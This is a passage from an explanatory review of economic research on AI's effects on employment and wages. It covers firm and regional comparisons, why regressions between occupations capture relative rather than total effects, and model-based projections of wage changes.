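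They use an instrument based on universities because fast-growing firms may adopt more AI. A firm that has long hired from a university that starts producing many AI graduates can adopt AI more cheaply. With this instrument, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. The instrument would fail if those universities also began producing better graduates in other fields who helped the firm grow.

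Call-centre work could be at a disadvantage on both measures, since a customer service chatbot can affect most of an agent's tasks. But the estimates cover AI only up to 2023, almost all of it before generative AI. The online résumés also over-represent professionals, so they are weak evidence about cashiers or cooks. And if a company closes its call centre and stops advertising for agents, there are no new adverts to show how agents' tasks changed.

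The results for food preparation and serving are more informative about exposure regressions, which usually treat these jobs as an unaffected comparison group. AI can do little of this work, yet these jobs' share of total employment fell because restaurants and similar employers adopt less AI and grow more slowly than companies that adopt more.

Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor, Despite AI*, also compare workers in the same firm and year, but they use American tax records of annual wages. At firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, wages grew 2 to 3 percent faster for workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations than for their colleagues. Results differed widely between firms, and at those that were shedding workers, the exposed group lost between 5.7 and 7.3 log points by two years after adoption. The most exposed occupations include economists and management analysts,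 so low-skill workers appear mainly in the comparison group. The data end in 2023.

### Relative effects and total effects

All comparisons between occupations share one limit. They measure how exposed jobs fared relative to others, and AI may have changed the others too.

Suppose there are 100 office clerk jobs and 100 food service jobs. AI replaces ten of the clerks, who move to food service jobs. Pay in food service falls because more people are competing for the work.

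| | Exposed office jobs | Unexposed food-service jobs | Difference the regression reports | Actual average or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in pay | −4% | −3% | −1 point | −3.5% |
| Change in employment | −10% | +10% | −20 points | 0% |

The regression's year effect absorbs the 3 percent pay cut that both groups share, so the exposure coefficient shows only the remaining 1 percent. A reader who took the coefficient for the total effect would conclude that AI had barely lowered pay and that food-service workers had lost nothing. For employment, the regression overstates the effect. It double-counts each clerk who moves to food service, as a loss in offices and a gain in food service, which produces a gap of 20 points although nobody is out of work.

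Neither average shows what happened to the clerks who moved. A clerk who left an $18-an-hour office job for a kitchen job that used to pay $14 now earns $13.58, about 25 percent less than in the office.

Spillovers can also be positive. If AI makes companies more productive and their customers richer, people might eat out more, and pay could rise by 3 percent in food service and 1 percent in offices. The regression estimate would be −2 percent even though pay had risen in both groups.

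Comparing regions can reveal some of these spillovers. A researcher could check whether food-service pay fell more in towns where many clerks lost their jobs than in similar towns where few did. But regional comparisons miss anything that affects every town, such as higher national income.

Huang's negative regional estimates are consistent with either a national gain or a national loss in employment and wages. She builds a model of trade between regions and chooses its parameters so that it reproduces those estimates exactly. In the model, if AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 27 percent, one more AI-adopting firm per thousand raises national employment as a share of the working-age population by 0.14 percentage points and wages by 0.99 percent. With smaller savings, displacement outweighs the extra demand and both effects can be negative. Across the cost savings she considers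 realistic, the employment effect ranges from −0.2 to +0.15 percentage points and the wage effect from −0.8 to +1.0 percent.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers have been small in Denmark. If chatbots haven't changed the pay or employment of people and workplaces that use them, there is little to spill over. The 11 occupations have also kept a stable share of about 20 percent of Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5 percent of non-users say that chatbots haven't affected their pay. This is good evidence against large effects up to the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about jobs lost at contractors or through hiring freezes, which workplace adoption doesn't measure.

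National data show the total change but not its cause. Unemployment has risen about equally in the most and least exposed occupations, so SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, concludes that the job market has weakened broadly and that AI's effect is probably small. But if AI displaced clerks who then competed for kitchen jobs, unemployment would also rise in both groups.

Data on how people move between jobs can help separate these explanations. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that since the introduction of large language models, rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among others. Less job switching would slow the spread of lower pay from offices to kitchens. But people who can't find office work may still take other jobs, so researchers would need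 to track where they go.

To estimate the total effect, researchers need to know what pay and employment would have been without AI. They can't observe an American economy without AI, so they have to build a model. The model must specify how easily clerks can move into other work, how much pay there falls when they do, and how much extra demand AI creates.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate a model in which workers choose occupations according to their skills and what they can learn on the job, and pay adjusts until supply matches demand. They use career data from a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979. In the model, AI can make workers more productive, take over tasks, or simplify tasks so that less skilled people can do them.

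In the middle scenario for AI progress, administrative employment shrinks sharply, while construction and manufacturing become more important. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most, because simpler tasks let more people compete for the jobs. Average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent.

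These figures are projections that depend heavily on the assumptions. The main version assumes that every worker adopts AI. Current usage data suggest that the cost of adopting it is highest for lower-skill workers. When Althoff and Reichardt add this cost, the wage ratio still falls by 15 percent, but the average wage gain shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent.
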